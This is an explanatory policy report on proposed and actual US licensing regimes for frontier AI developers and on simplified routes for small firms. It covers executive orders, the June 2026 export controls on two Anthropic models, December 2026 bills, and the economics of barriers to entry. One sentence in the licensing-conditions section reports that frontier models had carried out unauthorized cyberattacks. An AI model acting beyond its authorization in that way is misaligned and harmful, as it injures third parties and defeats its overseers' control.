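# Simplified licensing routes for small AI developers

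## What a license is, and which AI rules are licenses

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) forbids developers to train or release certain models until a public authority gives permission. Governments already license banks, airlines, power plants and new drugs, and since 2023 researchers and legislators have proposed licensing the most capable AI systems too. The cost of applying, which a large firm can absorb, may lead a small one to give up or never start. One remedy is a simplified route, which requires less of some applicants in paperwork, fees, time or proof.

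The United States had no federal licensing law for AI developers in force in early December 2026. People have at times described many bills, a voluntary review scheme, and a brief, unusual episode of export control as licensing. Most of these are not licensing, and a small developer needs a simplified licensing route only where a rule requires a license.

### Permission, paperwork and inspection

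A license is a permission that someone must hold before an activity is lawful, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. A doctor who practises without one breaks the law even if no patient is harmed. Under a registration rule, a developer only has to give the authority the required information before going ahead. The developer may be fined for failing to register, but the authority cannot reject a registration on the merits of the developer's plan.

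A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report facts about its models and safety practices. California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. An audit duty requires the developer to let an outside body check those practices against a standard and report the results. The audit is part of a license only where the law requires a good report before the developer can release the model.

The vocabulary gets confusing when a bill licenses auditors rather than developers. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, combined several of these instruments, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI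 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license "independent verification organizations" to carry out third-party audits. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft and was introduced in July, kept the licensing of auditors.

A power to block a model is harder to classify because, as with a license, the authority can say no. The difference is that if the authority does nothing, the developer can release the model under a blocking power but not under a license. One proposed federal framework comes close to licensing. It would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not stop the release, and a developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology observed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that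 CAISI can keep up. The difference matters a lot to an applicant with little money, because a slow agency would delay release under a license, whereas under the proposed framework the model could be released without an evaluation.

### What the permission covers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made the fullest early case for licensing AI. Its two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. The paper treats licensing as the strictest in a series of tools that starts with voluntary certification, followed by a supervisory authority that can investigate developers and fine them for breaking safety standards. It argues for licensing because a license applies before a developer breaks the standards, while fines come afterward.

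Licensing could apply at two stages. A license to deploy would let a developer release a new frontier model widely once it had shown that the model met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A license to develop would come earlier. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run.

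Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons to require a license for developing a model as well as for releasing it. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers often use a new model internally and test it on hired workers for some time, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And some models may never go on general release, because the developer uses them to produce something else that it sells. Licenses for development have fewer precedents than licenses for release, but there are some. In the United States, for example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

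They added in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity at each stage. A license can therefore apply to any of four things: the company, the training run, the finished model or its release. A developer gets a company license once and then maintains it, but needs a new model license for every version and a training license before the model has earned any money. A small developer therefore has reason to care about what is licensed at least as much as about the length of the application form.

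Anderljung and colleagues set two conditions for licensing: there should be evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm, and other forms of regulation should look inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 met the first condition, and warned that licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. That judgment now looks dated, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that frontier models had since carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. The second condition is now more contested, and it is hard to settle while milder forms of regulation are so new.

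The white paper also suggests a starting point for a simplified route. Its contributors wrote that a development license should not burden new entrants too heavily, and that governments could subsidize compliance for smaller organizations. They conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, which employed many of them. But if licenses apply only to the highest-risk activities, most small developers will never need one. Relief would matter only to the few that work near the frontier, unless the law covers too many activities.

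### Training compute and the firms it sorts

Drawing that boundary requires a way to decide which models count. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Several US laws set it at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A processor that performs a quadrillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and 100,000 of them running continuously would take just under twelve days.

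The measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as an initial way to identify frontier models, but said it would need refining because better data and algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance.

AI developers fall roughly into three groups. The first group trains frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The second group trains smaller models of its own, often for a single industry or language. The third group builds products on other firms' models or fine-tunes them, which means training an existing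 model further, usually with far less compute than the original training.

This last group may or may not count as developers, depending on how the law is drafted. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball would make anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the fine-tuned version. Under that wording, a three-person firm could be a developer in the same legal sense as OpenAI, and both would have the same duties unless the law included a threshold or an exemption. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that countries and US states still disagree on such definitions and on scope, and warned that such details have held up legislation before.

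### Executive Order 14409 and the releases of June 2026

The federal government's nearest approach to licensing began with Executive Order 14409, which rules out licensing. President Trump signed the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models."

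Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model in development would be covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release. Under a final clause, the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

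This scheme is not a license under the definition above, because a developer that does not take part breaks no law. It also relies on a classified test rather than a compute threshold. This is awkward for a firm without regular government contacts, which can count its own computing operations but cannot run a classified test on itself, and so has to ask the government whether it is covered.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) reported that the department relaxed the controls on June 30, after about two weeks of work with the company, and that Anthropic restored global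 access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post that a license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

So for 18 days there was a license requirement in the strict sense, covering two named products of one company. Formally it concerned exports, but US export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so for a service with users everywhere the requirement worked as an order to withdraw the product.

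The government was softer with OpenAI. On June 26 the company introduced its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank opposed to much of what the administration does, argues that these events add up to a de facto licensing system, though it grants that no single step created one. It says an official's request carries a threat once the official has shown, with Anthropic, what may happen to a company that refuses.

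The argument that OpenAI was under pressure is persuasive, but the case for calling the arrangement a license is weaker. OpenAI could have complied because it feared export controls, or equally because it wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer and regulator. No statute required it to wait. Still, the practice seems to have lasted, since *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in December still described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

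The practice lacks a procedure. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. Five Democratic senators had already complained about opaque standards in an August 4 letter, which the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand released as *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A simplified route shortens a form, cuts a fee or relaxes a standard of proof. If the public can see none of these, a small developer cannot tell what it would be excused from. Knowing the right officials helps instead, which favors large firms.

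### The bills of December 2026

Congress could replace this with a licensing law, and a few members want it to. The clearest case is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Under the act, which Hashim and colleagues call a "full-on licensing regime," a developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that has no bill text yet, would license the company itself and require approval for high-risk systems.

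The SAFE AI Act comes close to requiring a license. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, described safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency authority to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. If a developer may deploy while the evaluators are still working, this is a strong blocking power rather than a license. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

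Blocking powers are the more popular choice. The revised FRONTIER Act has one but sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft with a similar power, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that included government authority to block unsafe models, which Common Dreams covered in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

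Other bills are less like licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after an incident. It would therefore take effect only once a system is running. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Senator Bernie Sanders would suspend work on advanced AI until a new department had set safety requirements. He would also ban superintelligence permanently, so developers could not apply for a license to build it.

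None of these proposals had become law by December 4, when the Associated Press reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could end up in a final bill. The accord that leading AI executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the president has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

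## Why licensing costs small developers more

If Congress passes a licensing law, it could burden small developers far more than large ones even if its requirements are the same for every applicant. Many application costs do not depend on the applicant's size, and a small firm has less money to pay them and to cover its expenses while it waits for a decision. Economists call this kind of obstacle a barrier to entry, but they have disagreed since the 1960s about what the term covers, and licensing is one of the disputed cases.

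### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Joe Bain, who coined the term "barrier to entry" in the 1950s, defined it as any advantage of established sellers that lets them keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined it more narrowly in 1968, as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already there do not bear. McAfee and Mialon (2004) explain in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* that Bain counted economies of scale and large capital requirements as barriers, whereas Stigler did not if newcomers and incumbents had access to the same technology.

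If every developer needs a license for each new model, OpenAI pays the same as a newcomer, so licensing is not a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition. It is a barrier under that definition if the law lets existing developers continue without applying. Under Bain's definition, licensing could be a barrier in both cases.

Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, uses a small model to show why Bain's version predicts entry better. A single firm initially serves a market in which the quantity sold equals 1 minus the price and production costs nothing. Each newcomer must spend a sum F that it can never recover. If N newcomers join, each firm earns 1/(N+2)² before subtracting F, so N newcomers can enter profitably only if F is less than that amount, regardless of what the incumbent once paid. For one newcomer, the limit is 1/9, or about 0.111.

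In an example with invented numbers, if entry costs 0.10, one newcomer enters and the price falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If a license raises the cost of entry to 0.12, nobody enters and the price stays at 1/2, even if the incumbent pays the same amount for its own license.

In Schmalensee's model, another entrant always helps consumers but can leave society as a whole worse off, because it duplicates the entry cost. This applies to AI, where every newcomer repeats an expensive training run. The case for easing entry therefore rests on what consumers gain from competition.

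Neither classic definition deals with time, so McAfee and Mialon separate "economic" barriers, which fit Stigler's definition, from "antitrust" barriers, which are costs that harm society by delaying entry. A long wait for a license can be a barrier in this second sense even when everybody has to wait.

The United States made a similar point about licenses in a note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005). Some states had proposed letting only lawyers supervise the closing of a house sale. The rule would have applied to everyone, but it would have kept out cheaper firms that handled only closings and didn't need a lawyer's courtroom training. An AI law would have much the same effect if it held a firm that adapts models for dentists to requirements written for a frontier laboratory.

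For judging licenses, a workable definition of a barrier to entry is a cost or delay that keeps new firms out of a market and that established firms bear less of. This definition lies between Bain's and Stigler's. It includes a license that every firm needs, if the license takes a much larger share of a newcomer's money or time.

### Fees, waiting and the risk of refusal

The US has no license for AI developers, so these figures are illustrative. If an application cost $3 million in lawyers, outside evaluators and staff time, it would equal 30% of a $10 million training budget but only 0.3% of a $1 billion one.

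The authority takes six months to decide, during which the small developer pays $1.5 million a month for salaries, rent and cloud contracts. The wait therefore costs it $9 million, three times as much as the $3 million application. Together they cost $12 million, more than the training. Waiving the full $3 million would save the firm as much as shortening the wait by two months.

While a large developer waits for a license, revenue from the models it has already released covers its payroll, even though its monthly costs may be a hundred times higher than a small developer's. A firm whose only model is awaiting a license has no such income, and its model grows older while competitors release theirs.

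The authority may also reject the application. Suppose the small developer's model would earn $30 million in revenue after release, and the firm has spent $22 million on training, applying and waiting by the time of the decision. If approval is certain, it makes a profit of $8 million. If the authority approves only seven in ten such applications, the firm's expected revenue is $21 million against $22 million in costs, so a sensible founder would not start the project.

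The success rate the firm needs to break even depends on when the authority decides. If the authority rules before training begins, a refusal saves the firm the $10 million, and the firm breaks even when six in ten applications succeed. If the firm instead needs a license to release the trained model, more than seven in ten must succeed.

A firm with only one model cannot absorb a refusal the way a large laboratory that files for several models a year can. McAfee and Mialon also describe how, because money spent on entry cannot be recovered, a firm that is unsure of its prospects may do best to wait and learn more before committing. Neither sunk costs nor uncertainty need stop a firm on its own, but together they delay entry. A new licensing authority with no record of decisions would give founders a good reason to let someone else apply first.

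All this makes it harder to raise money. The founders in the example have to raise $22 million before their first sale instead of $10 million, and persuade investors to accept a risk unrelated to the quality of the product. The App Association (2025), a trade group that lobbies against differing state AI laws, says investors "are unlikely to fund compliance programs" and grow cautious when they cannot tell what the rules will be. This is plausible, but the group offers no investment data, and it is writing about laws that vary by state rather than about a license.

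### What firms of different sizes pay

US data do not support the claim that the smallest firms always pay the most for regulation relative to their size.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of each firm's wage bill goes to following government rules. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, used the ratings to estimate how much of each occupation's work is compliance, and applied those estimates to wage records from about 1.2 million establishments between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% to 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

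The share rises with firm size, then falls. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share about 47% greater than the smallest firms do and 18% greater than the largest, so the largest firms spend a share about a quarter greater than the smallest. Trebbi and Zhang repeat the 47% and 18% figures in the published version of the paper.

Compliance costs relative to firm size may rise at first because many US rules exempt small firms, so a firm takes on more duties as it grows. These relative costs may fall beyond about 500 employees because a big company can give the work to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that more lenient inspections of small firms explain the pattern.

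So the smallest firms face lower costs at least partly because legislators chose to spare them, and a license without an exemption would remove that protection. The measure also omits many of the costs a license would impose on a new firm: learning the rules, setting up a compliance system, paying outside lawyers, and losing profits to regulatory risk. It covers only existing firms, so the data exclude founders who looked at the requirements and gave up. The study refutes the claim that small firms always pay most, but it is weak evidence about licensing.

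If a simplified licensing route ends abruptly at a certain size, the burden shifts to firms growing past that size, which are often the ones closest to challenging an incumbent.

### Apps that never appeared

Researchers have to look for missing products to find the founders who gave up. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%.

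The law affected existing and planned apps differently. Developers with an app already in the store knew what it earned and had to pay only to make it comply, while those with just an idea had to guess the revenue and pay the full, now higher, cost of development. Existing apps therefore left when the law took effect, but developers could stop creating new ones as soon as they knew about it. An AI licensing law with a long lead time, like the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act draft, might likewise deter newcomers before anyone has applied for a license.

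Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the costs deterred future successes as well as failures. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

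How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. The GDPR applied to anyone handling Europeans' data, which left few unaffected apps for comparison, so other causes may account for part of the drop. The law also reduced revenue by restricting targeted advertising, which a license would not do. But a license would make developers wait for permission, which the GDPR did not. The study is good evidence that compliance costs can keep new software off the market, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many AI developers a license would deter.

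### Cost estimates for AI rules

Estimates of what AI rules cost come mainly from Europe, and most are from groups that had a position to defend. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, studied the planned AI Act for the European Commission. They put the cost of compliance at 17% of investment in AI, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. A single percentage cannot show whether small firms pay more, because it does not separate out fixed costs.

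In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) objected that he had misread its numbers. Most of the cost is for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. CEPS had estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it €71,400 a year.

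The top of that range plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400, almost exactly Mueller's figure. The two sides disagreed less about the amount than about which companies would have to pay it. CEPS pointed out that only a company without a quality management system bears the full cost. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reported that Commission staff left the cost out of their own assessment, arguing that most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system and that including the cost would be "misleading." That may be fair when estimating the cost to the whole industry, but it is wrong when estimating a barrier to entry, because new firms are the least likely to have such a system.

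The policy memo *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that five people would work full-time for three months to make one general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, comply with the European Parliament's version of the Act. If each person costs the firm $400,000 a year, a figure chosen here for illustration, the staff time costs $500,000. That is 5% of a $10 million training budget and 0.05% of a $1 billion one. The gap between the firms is as wide as in the licensing example, but many startups could afford this sum.

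The Commission has since accepted that paperwork burdens smaller companies. Eunews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed simpler technical documentation for them and expected savings of at least €225 million a year. Without the number of firms, that total doesn't show how much each would save.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the US frontier laws. The App Association concedes that the full financial impact of state AI laws "remains unclear" and instead cites the European 17% figure, which applies to a different law with a different scope.

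### Do large laboratories want licensing to keep rivals out?

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in the Senate that a government agency should license AI companies. He meant a license for the most capable systems, and said that new rules should not slow down smaller companies. Many critics nevertheless concluded that the market leader was asking the government to keep out new competitors.

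Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that a license would be an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers and would entrench the incumbents. He also thinks licensing is unnecessary because competition already pushes companies to make chatbots less biased and more accurate. That second argument concerns what chatbots tell their users, and it does not extend easily to cyberattacks, whose victims are not customers and cannot switch to a competitor. His argument about market entry does not depend on his argument about competition.

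The critics' fears have precedents. In many US states, a health care provider must obtain a "certificate of need" before opening certain facilities, by showing that the area lacks the service. The American note to the OECD records that existing providers often oppose these applications and have in some cases kept competitors out for decades. A company that relies on a scarce license has no need to watch for new rivals. The note also quotes a former head of a competition agency, who observed that when regulators succeed against private restraints on competition, firms put more effort into seeking public ones.

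Defenders of licensing can answer that a rule may be right even if its advocate profits from it, and that a license required only for the most capable systems would apply to OpenAI itself and a few of its competitors. Altman also did not welcome every regulation. Eight days after his testimony, he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of its rules. An authority that can refuse permission can also harm incumbents. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw two models it was already selling.

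These replies address motive reasonably well, but they do less to show that licensing would leave competition unharmed. OpenAI loses little by exempting small firms if those firms are its customers. The companies that might one day take its business are just behind the frontier, and they would need a license for the most capable systems as soon as they caught up. Licensing could therefore protect the incumbents even if Altman was sincere.

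### Developers that can afford to apply

However, the companies just behind the frontier are not poor. For a developer that spends more than $100 million on computing power, a $3 million application adds less than 3% to that cost, which seems unlikely to stop it from building the model.

A licence application is especially demanding if it has to include a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In nuclear power and some other industries, a regulator has to approve a safety case before it licenses a facility. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) accept that a safety case often costs a developer more than following fixed rules would, and leaves the developer less certain of its legal position. They think frontier developers can bear this because frontier development takes so much money that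 only well-resourced companies attempt it.

Filing costs probably do weigh more heavily on small developers, but the cost of delay grows with the size of the firm. A developer ten times the size of the small one in the example, with running costs of $15 million a month, would lose $90 million in a six-month wait. If it had no earlier model on sale, it would have to borrow or raise the full amount.

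Well-funded developers also differ in how much risk management they already have in place. Buhl and colleagues expect little extra spending on risk management from companies that already manage their risks to a high standard, and note that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. A newcomer has to build its risk management first, along with the quality management system that the European rules require. Templates and shared standards would reduce the cost of the documents, but the newcomer would still have to do the safety work they describe.

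The objection weakens quickly for developers further from the frontier. The same $3 million application would cost three times a $1 million training budget, and 60 times the $50,000 a firm might spend fine-tuning somebody else's model. The argument about burden is therefore strongest when licensing applies far below the frontier. The smallest of these firms could not afford even a much cheaper application, so they would need an exemption. A challenger with $100 million to spend would gain little from a lower fee, or from the kind of subsidy for entrants that Cole Salvador has proposed, unless the authority also had to decide quickly.

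## Kinds of simplified route and the licensing proposals that contain them

Applying for a license takes money and time and creates uncertainty, and relief from one of these burdens can leave the others unchanged. The small developer in the earlier example would break even only if more than 70% of such applications succeeded. That threshold would fall to 63% if someone else paid the full $3 million cost of its application, to 53% if the authority decided in two months instead of six, and to 43% with both kinds of relief.

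Most relief reduces safety, because an authority that examines an application more briefly, or never sees it, will miss some dangerous models. The kinds of relief differ in which burden they lighten and which check they give up.

### Relief that skips the decision

An exemption removes a developer or a model from the licensing requirement. The developer does not have to apply or wait for approval, and it cannot be refused. The authority gives up all its checks and may not know that the developer exists. The developer still faces some uncertainty, because it has to work out for itself whether it qualifies and breaks the law if it wrongly decides that it does.

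Registering instead of applying for a license requires only a modest filing from the developer and still keeps the authority informed. Anderljung and colleagues count registration and reporting among the basic parts of frontier regulation because they let regulators see what companies are building. The authority gives up the power to refuse permission, but it knows whom to inspect, and the law can require a full application later if the model turns out to be more capable than expected.

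Under self-certification, the developer tests its own model against a legal standard and declares that the model passes, without waiting for approval. Its filing costs may hardly fall, though, because a careful developer still does the testing behind the declaration, and it now risks being punished for a false statement instead of being refused approval. The authority no longer checks the model independently before release.

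California's legislature considered a version of this in 2024. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was not a licensing bill, but it would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. These duties were heavy enough that its drafters included an exemption from most of them. Under an early text of the bill, a developer could determine before training that a model qualified for this "limited duty exemption." The developer had to be able to rule out, with a margin for safety, that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, and had to certify this to the state under penalty of perjury.

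The exemption's weakness was that developers had to certify a model in advance. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned the year before, so a developer that was honest about its uncertainty could seldom have certified a model more powerful than existing ones. An overconfident developer could have skipped the safeguards. The exemption also did little for small firms, because SB 1047 covered only models that took an enormous amount of computing to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill, as the same committee (2025) noted.

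### Relief within the procedure

One simplified route uses a short form and a fast decision. The authority still decides whether to grant a license, but it relies on a few facts and has to trust the applicant's description of its own product. The applicant saves time and money, though the authority can still refuse the application. A deadline helps only if the applicant may go ahead when the authority hasn't decided in time. Under that rule, if the authority is too overworked to review applications before the deadline, the route becomes registration.

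Lower fees keep all of the authority's checks in place, but they don't shorten the wait, and the government fee may be a small part of what an applicant pays. In the example, the entire $3 million went to lawyers, outside evaluators and staff time.

Subsidies can cover those costs too. Cole Salvador's 2024 plan, Certified Safe, would require the largest AI projects to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. Salvador suggests subsidizing entrants and having the agency work with them more closely, though they would still need both approvals. The closer help could be worth more than the money, because a newcomer that learns early what evidence the agency expects doesn't pay for the wrong tests and is less likely to have to apply again. But officials who have spent a year helping with an application may find it awkward to turn it down.

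A provisional license lets a developer release a model to a limited number of users, or on a limited scale, while the authority is still examining it, so the developer earns some revenue during the wait. In the example, a limited release that covered half of the firm's monthly costs would save it $4.5 million over six months, more than it would save if someone else paid for the whole application. But people outside the company could then use the model before the authority has made its decision.

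OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 was similar, although no law required a license. According to a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company told the government which partners were taking part. The limited stage lasted less than two weeks. A firm with one product and a few months of cash could survive that far more easily than six months without sales.

Limits on users work best against harms that grow with the number of users. They are less effective for a model that a few skilled people could use to attack a power grid, although the authority can at least ask who the first users are. They cannot work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

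Many small firms build on another company's model, and the most useful relief for them may be to rely on that company's approval. The authority examines the underlying model once, and firms that adapt it need no license of their own or only have to file a short notice. This removes nearly all of their filing costs and delay. However, the authority does not check what the adaptation changes, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Later versions of SB 1047 similarly placed no developer duties on a firm that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model.

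Reliance also carries a risk for the small firm, because its permission lasts only as long as the other company's. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, a business built on either of them would have lost its product for 18 days through no fault of its own.

In a sandbox, a firm tests its product for a limited time under relaxed rules while officials supervise. The firm gets to market sooner and learns how the regulator thinks, which reduces uncertainty. However, it has to apply for a place, and it still needs the ordinary license when the period ends. The authority also needs enough staff to observe the firm closely in place of requiring full compliance.

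The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, uses the name for a looser arrangement. AI companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that obstruct a product. Waivers would last two years and be renewable. Companies of any size could apply, but a large one with a regulatory department is better placed to identify the rule that obstructs it and argue for a waiver. The bill covers existing rules, so it would provide a route through licensing only if Congress passed a licensing law and let the office waive that too.

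### The Center for AI Policy's bill of 2024

Few AI licensing proposals are detailed enough to show what an applicant would have to file. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is an exception. The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published it in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a complete draft that legislators can adopt or adapt. The Center wanted a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to run the permits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the draft clause by clause in *RTFB*, writing as thezvi.

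The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern and places no duties on developers of low-concern systems. Initially, a system belongs in this tier if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in several US laws. A hundred of the processors described earlier would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days, so a well-funded startup could cross the bill's threshold. Mowshowitz, who favors regulating frontier AI, thought it should be higher.

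A system trained with 10^24 FLOP or more is of medium concern unless it meets the test for a higher tier. The developer must register its training plan in advance, stating who will train the system, where and for what purpose, and the maximum computing power it will use. It must also give the system's final scores on benchmarks the agency selects, which Mowshowitz found odd because the system would not exist yet. The developer then tests the system every month. If the system reaches 80% on any benchmark the bill uses to identify dangerous systems, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

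This middle tier requires registration instead of a license, but it includes a trigger that can stop a training run and require the developer to apply for permits. The trigger is the worst part for a small developer, which has already paid for the run and must then apply with much of its money gone.

A system is of high concern if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it is at or very near the frontier. Here the developer needs permits, and there are four:

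- A hardware permit covers a particular collection of computing equipment.
- A training permit covers one system with the features that the developer declared.
- A permit for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, allows the holder to possess one set of them.
- A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users.

A developer that substantially changes the equipment, the features, the model or the users has to apply again. Existing systems are exempt. Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning, because each stage has its own risks, but he worried about how many applications a company would need in ordinary business. The burden depends on how readily the agency approves trivial changes. For example, a firm that updates its product every month but waits two months for each permit would never catch up.

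The bill would also create a tier of extremely high concern, which the agency would define within 12 months. Mowshowitz doubted that any system in this tier could meet the suggested conditions, which include mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned (that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend).

Three officials, drawn at random and helped by private technical evaluators, decide each application within 60 days. They can impose conditions or ask for revisions. A rejected applicant can go to an appeals board and then to the courts. The 60-day limit is a third of the wait in the earlier example, but the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet it.

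The officials score the developer's safety plans, along with its resources, abilities, reputation, plan for liability insurance and demonstrated ability to forecast what its systems will be able to do. A new firm has little money, no reputation and no forecasts to point to, so even with a harmless model and a sound plan, it could score below OpenAI on almost every criterion about the applicant itself. Mowshowitz objected that following the rules would not be enough to entitle anyone to a permit, and that the agency could use its discretion to reward insiders and lock out newcomers. He also saw a problem with the alternative. If everyone who technically qualifies gets a permit, the technical rules have to be strict enough to stop people who are determined to get around them, and stricter rules burden honest applicants more.

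### Who gets the two-page form

The bill's main simplification is a fast track with a form less than two pages long. Its examples of systems that should qualify are self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

These all have a specialized purpose, and the developer's size does not affect whether they qualify. Google could use the short form for its search and recommendation engines, and its sister company could use it for self-driving cars, but three people building a general-purpose chatbot near the frontier could not. The fast track may still favor small firms on average, because they are more likely to make specialized products, but some of the companies that benefit most would be among the largest in the world.

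The bill considers a developer's size only in its rules on application fees. It exempts research, fast-track applications and open-source projects from fees and adds support for small business, but gives no amounts. Mowshowitz remarked that a fee large enough to matter would be outrageous anyway. By his count, a high-concern model with open weights would fail at least five of the eight criteria for deployment, because its developer cannot trace it, shut it down or stop anyone from modifying it. The bill requires officials to weigh the benefits of openness and forbids them to reject such a model automatically, but a small developer that releases open weights might still be denied a permit, even if it is exempt from the fee.

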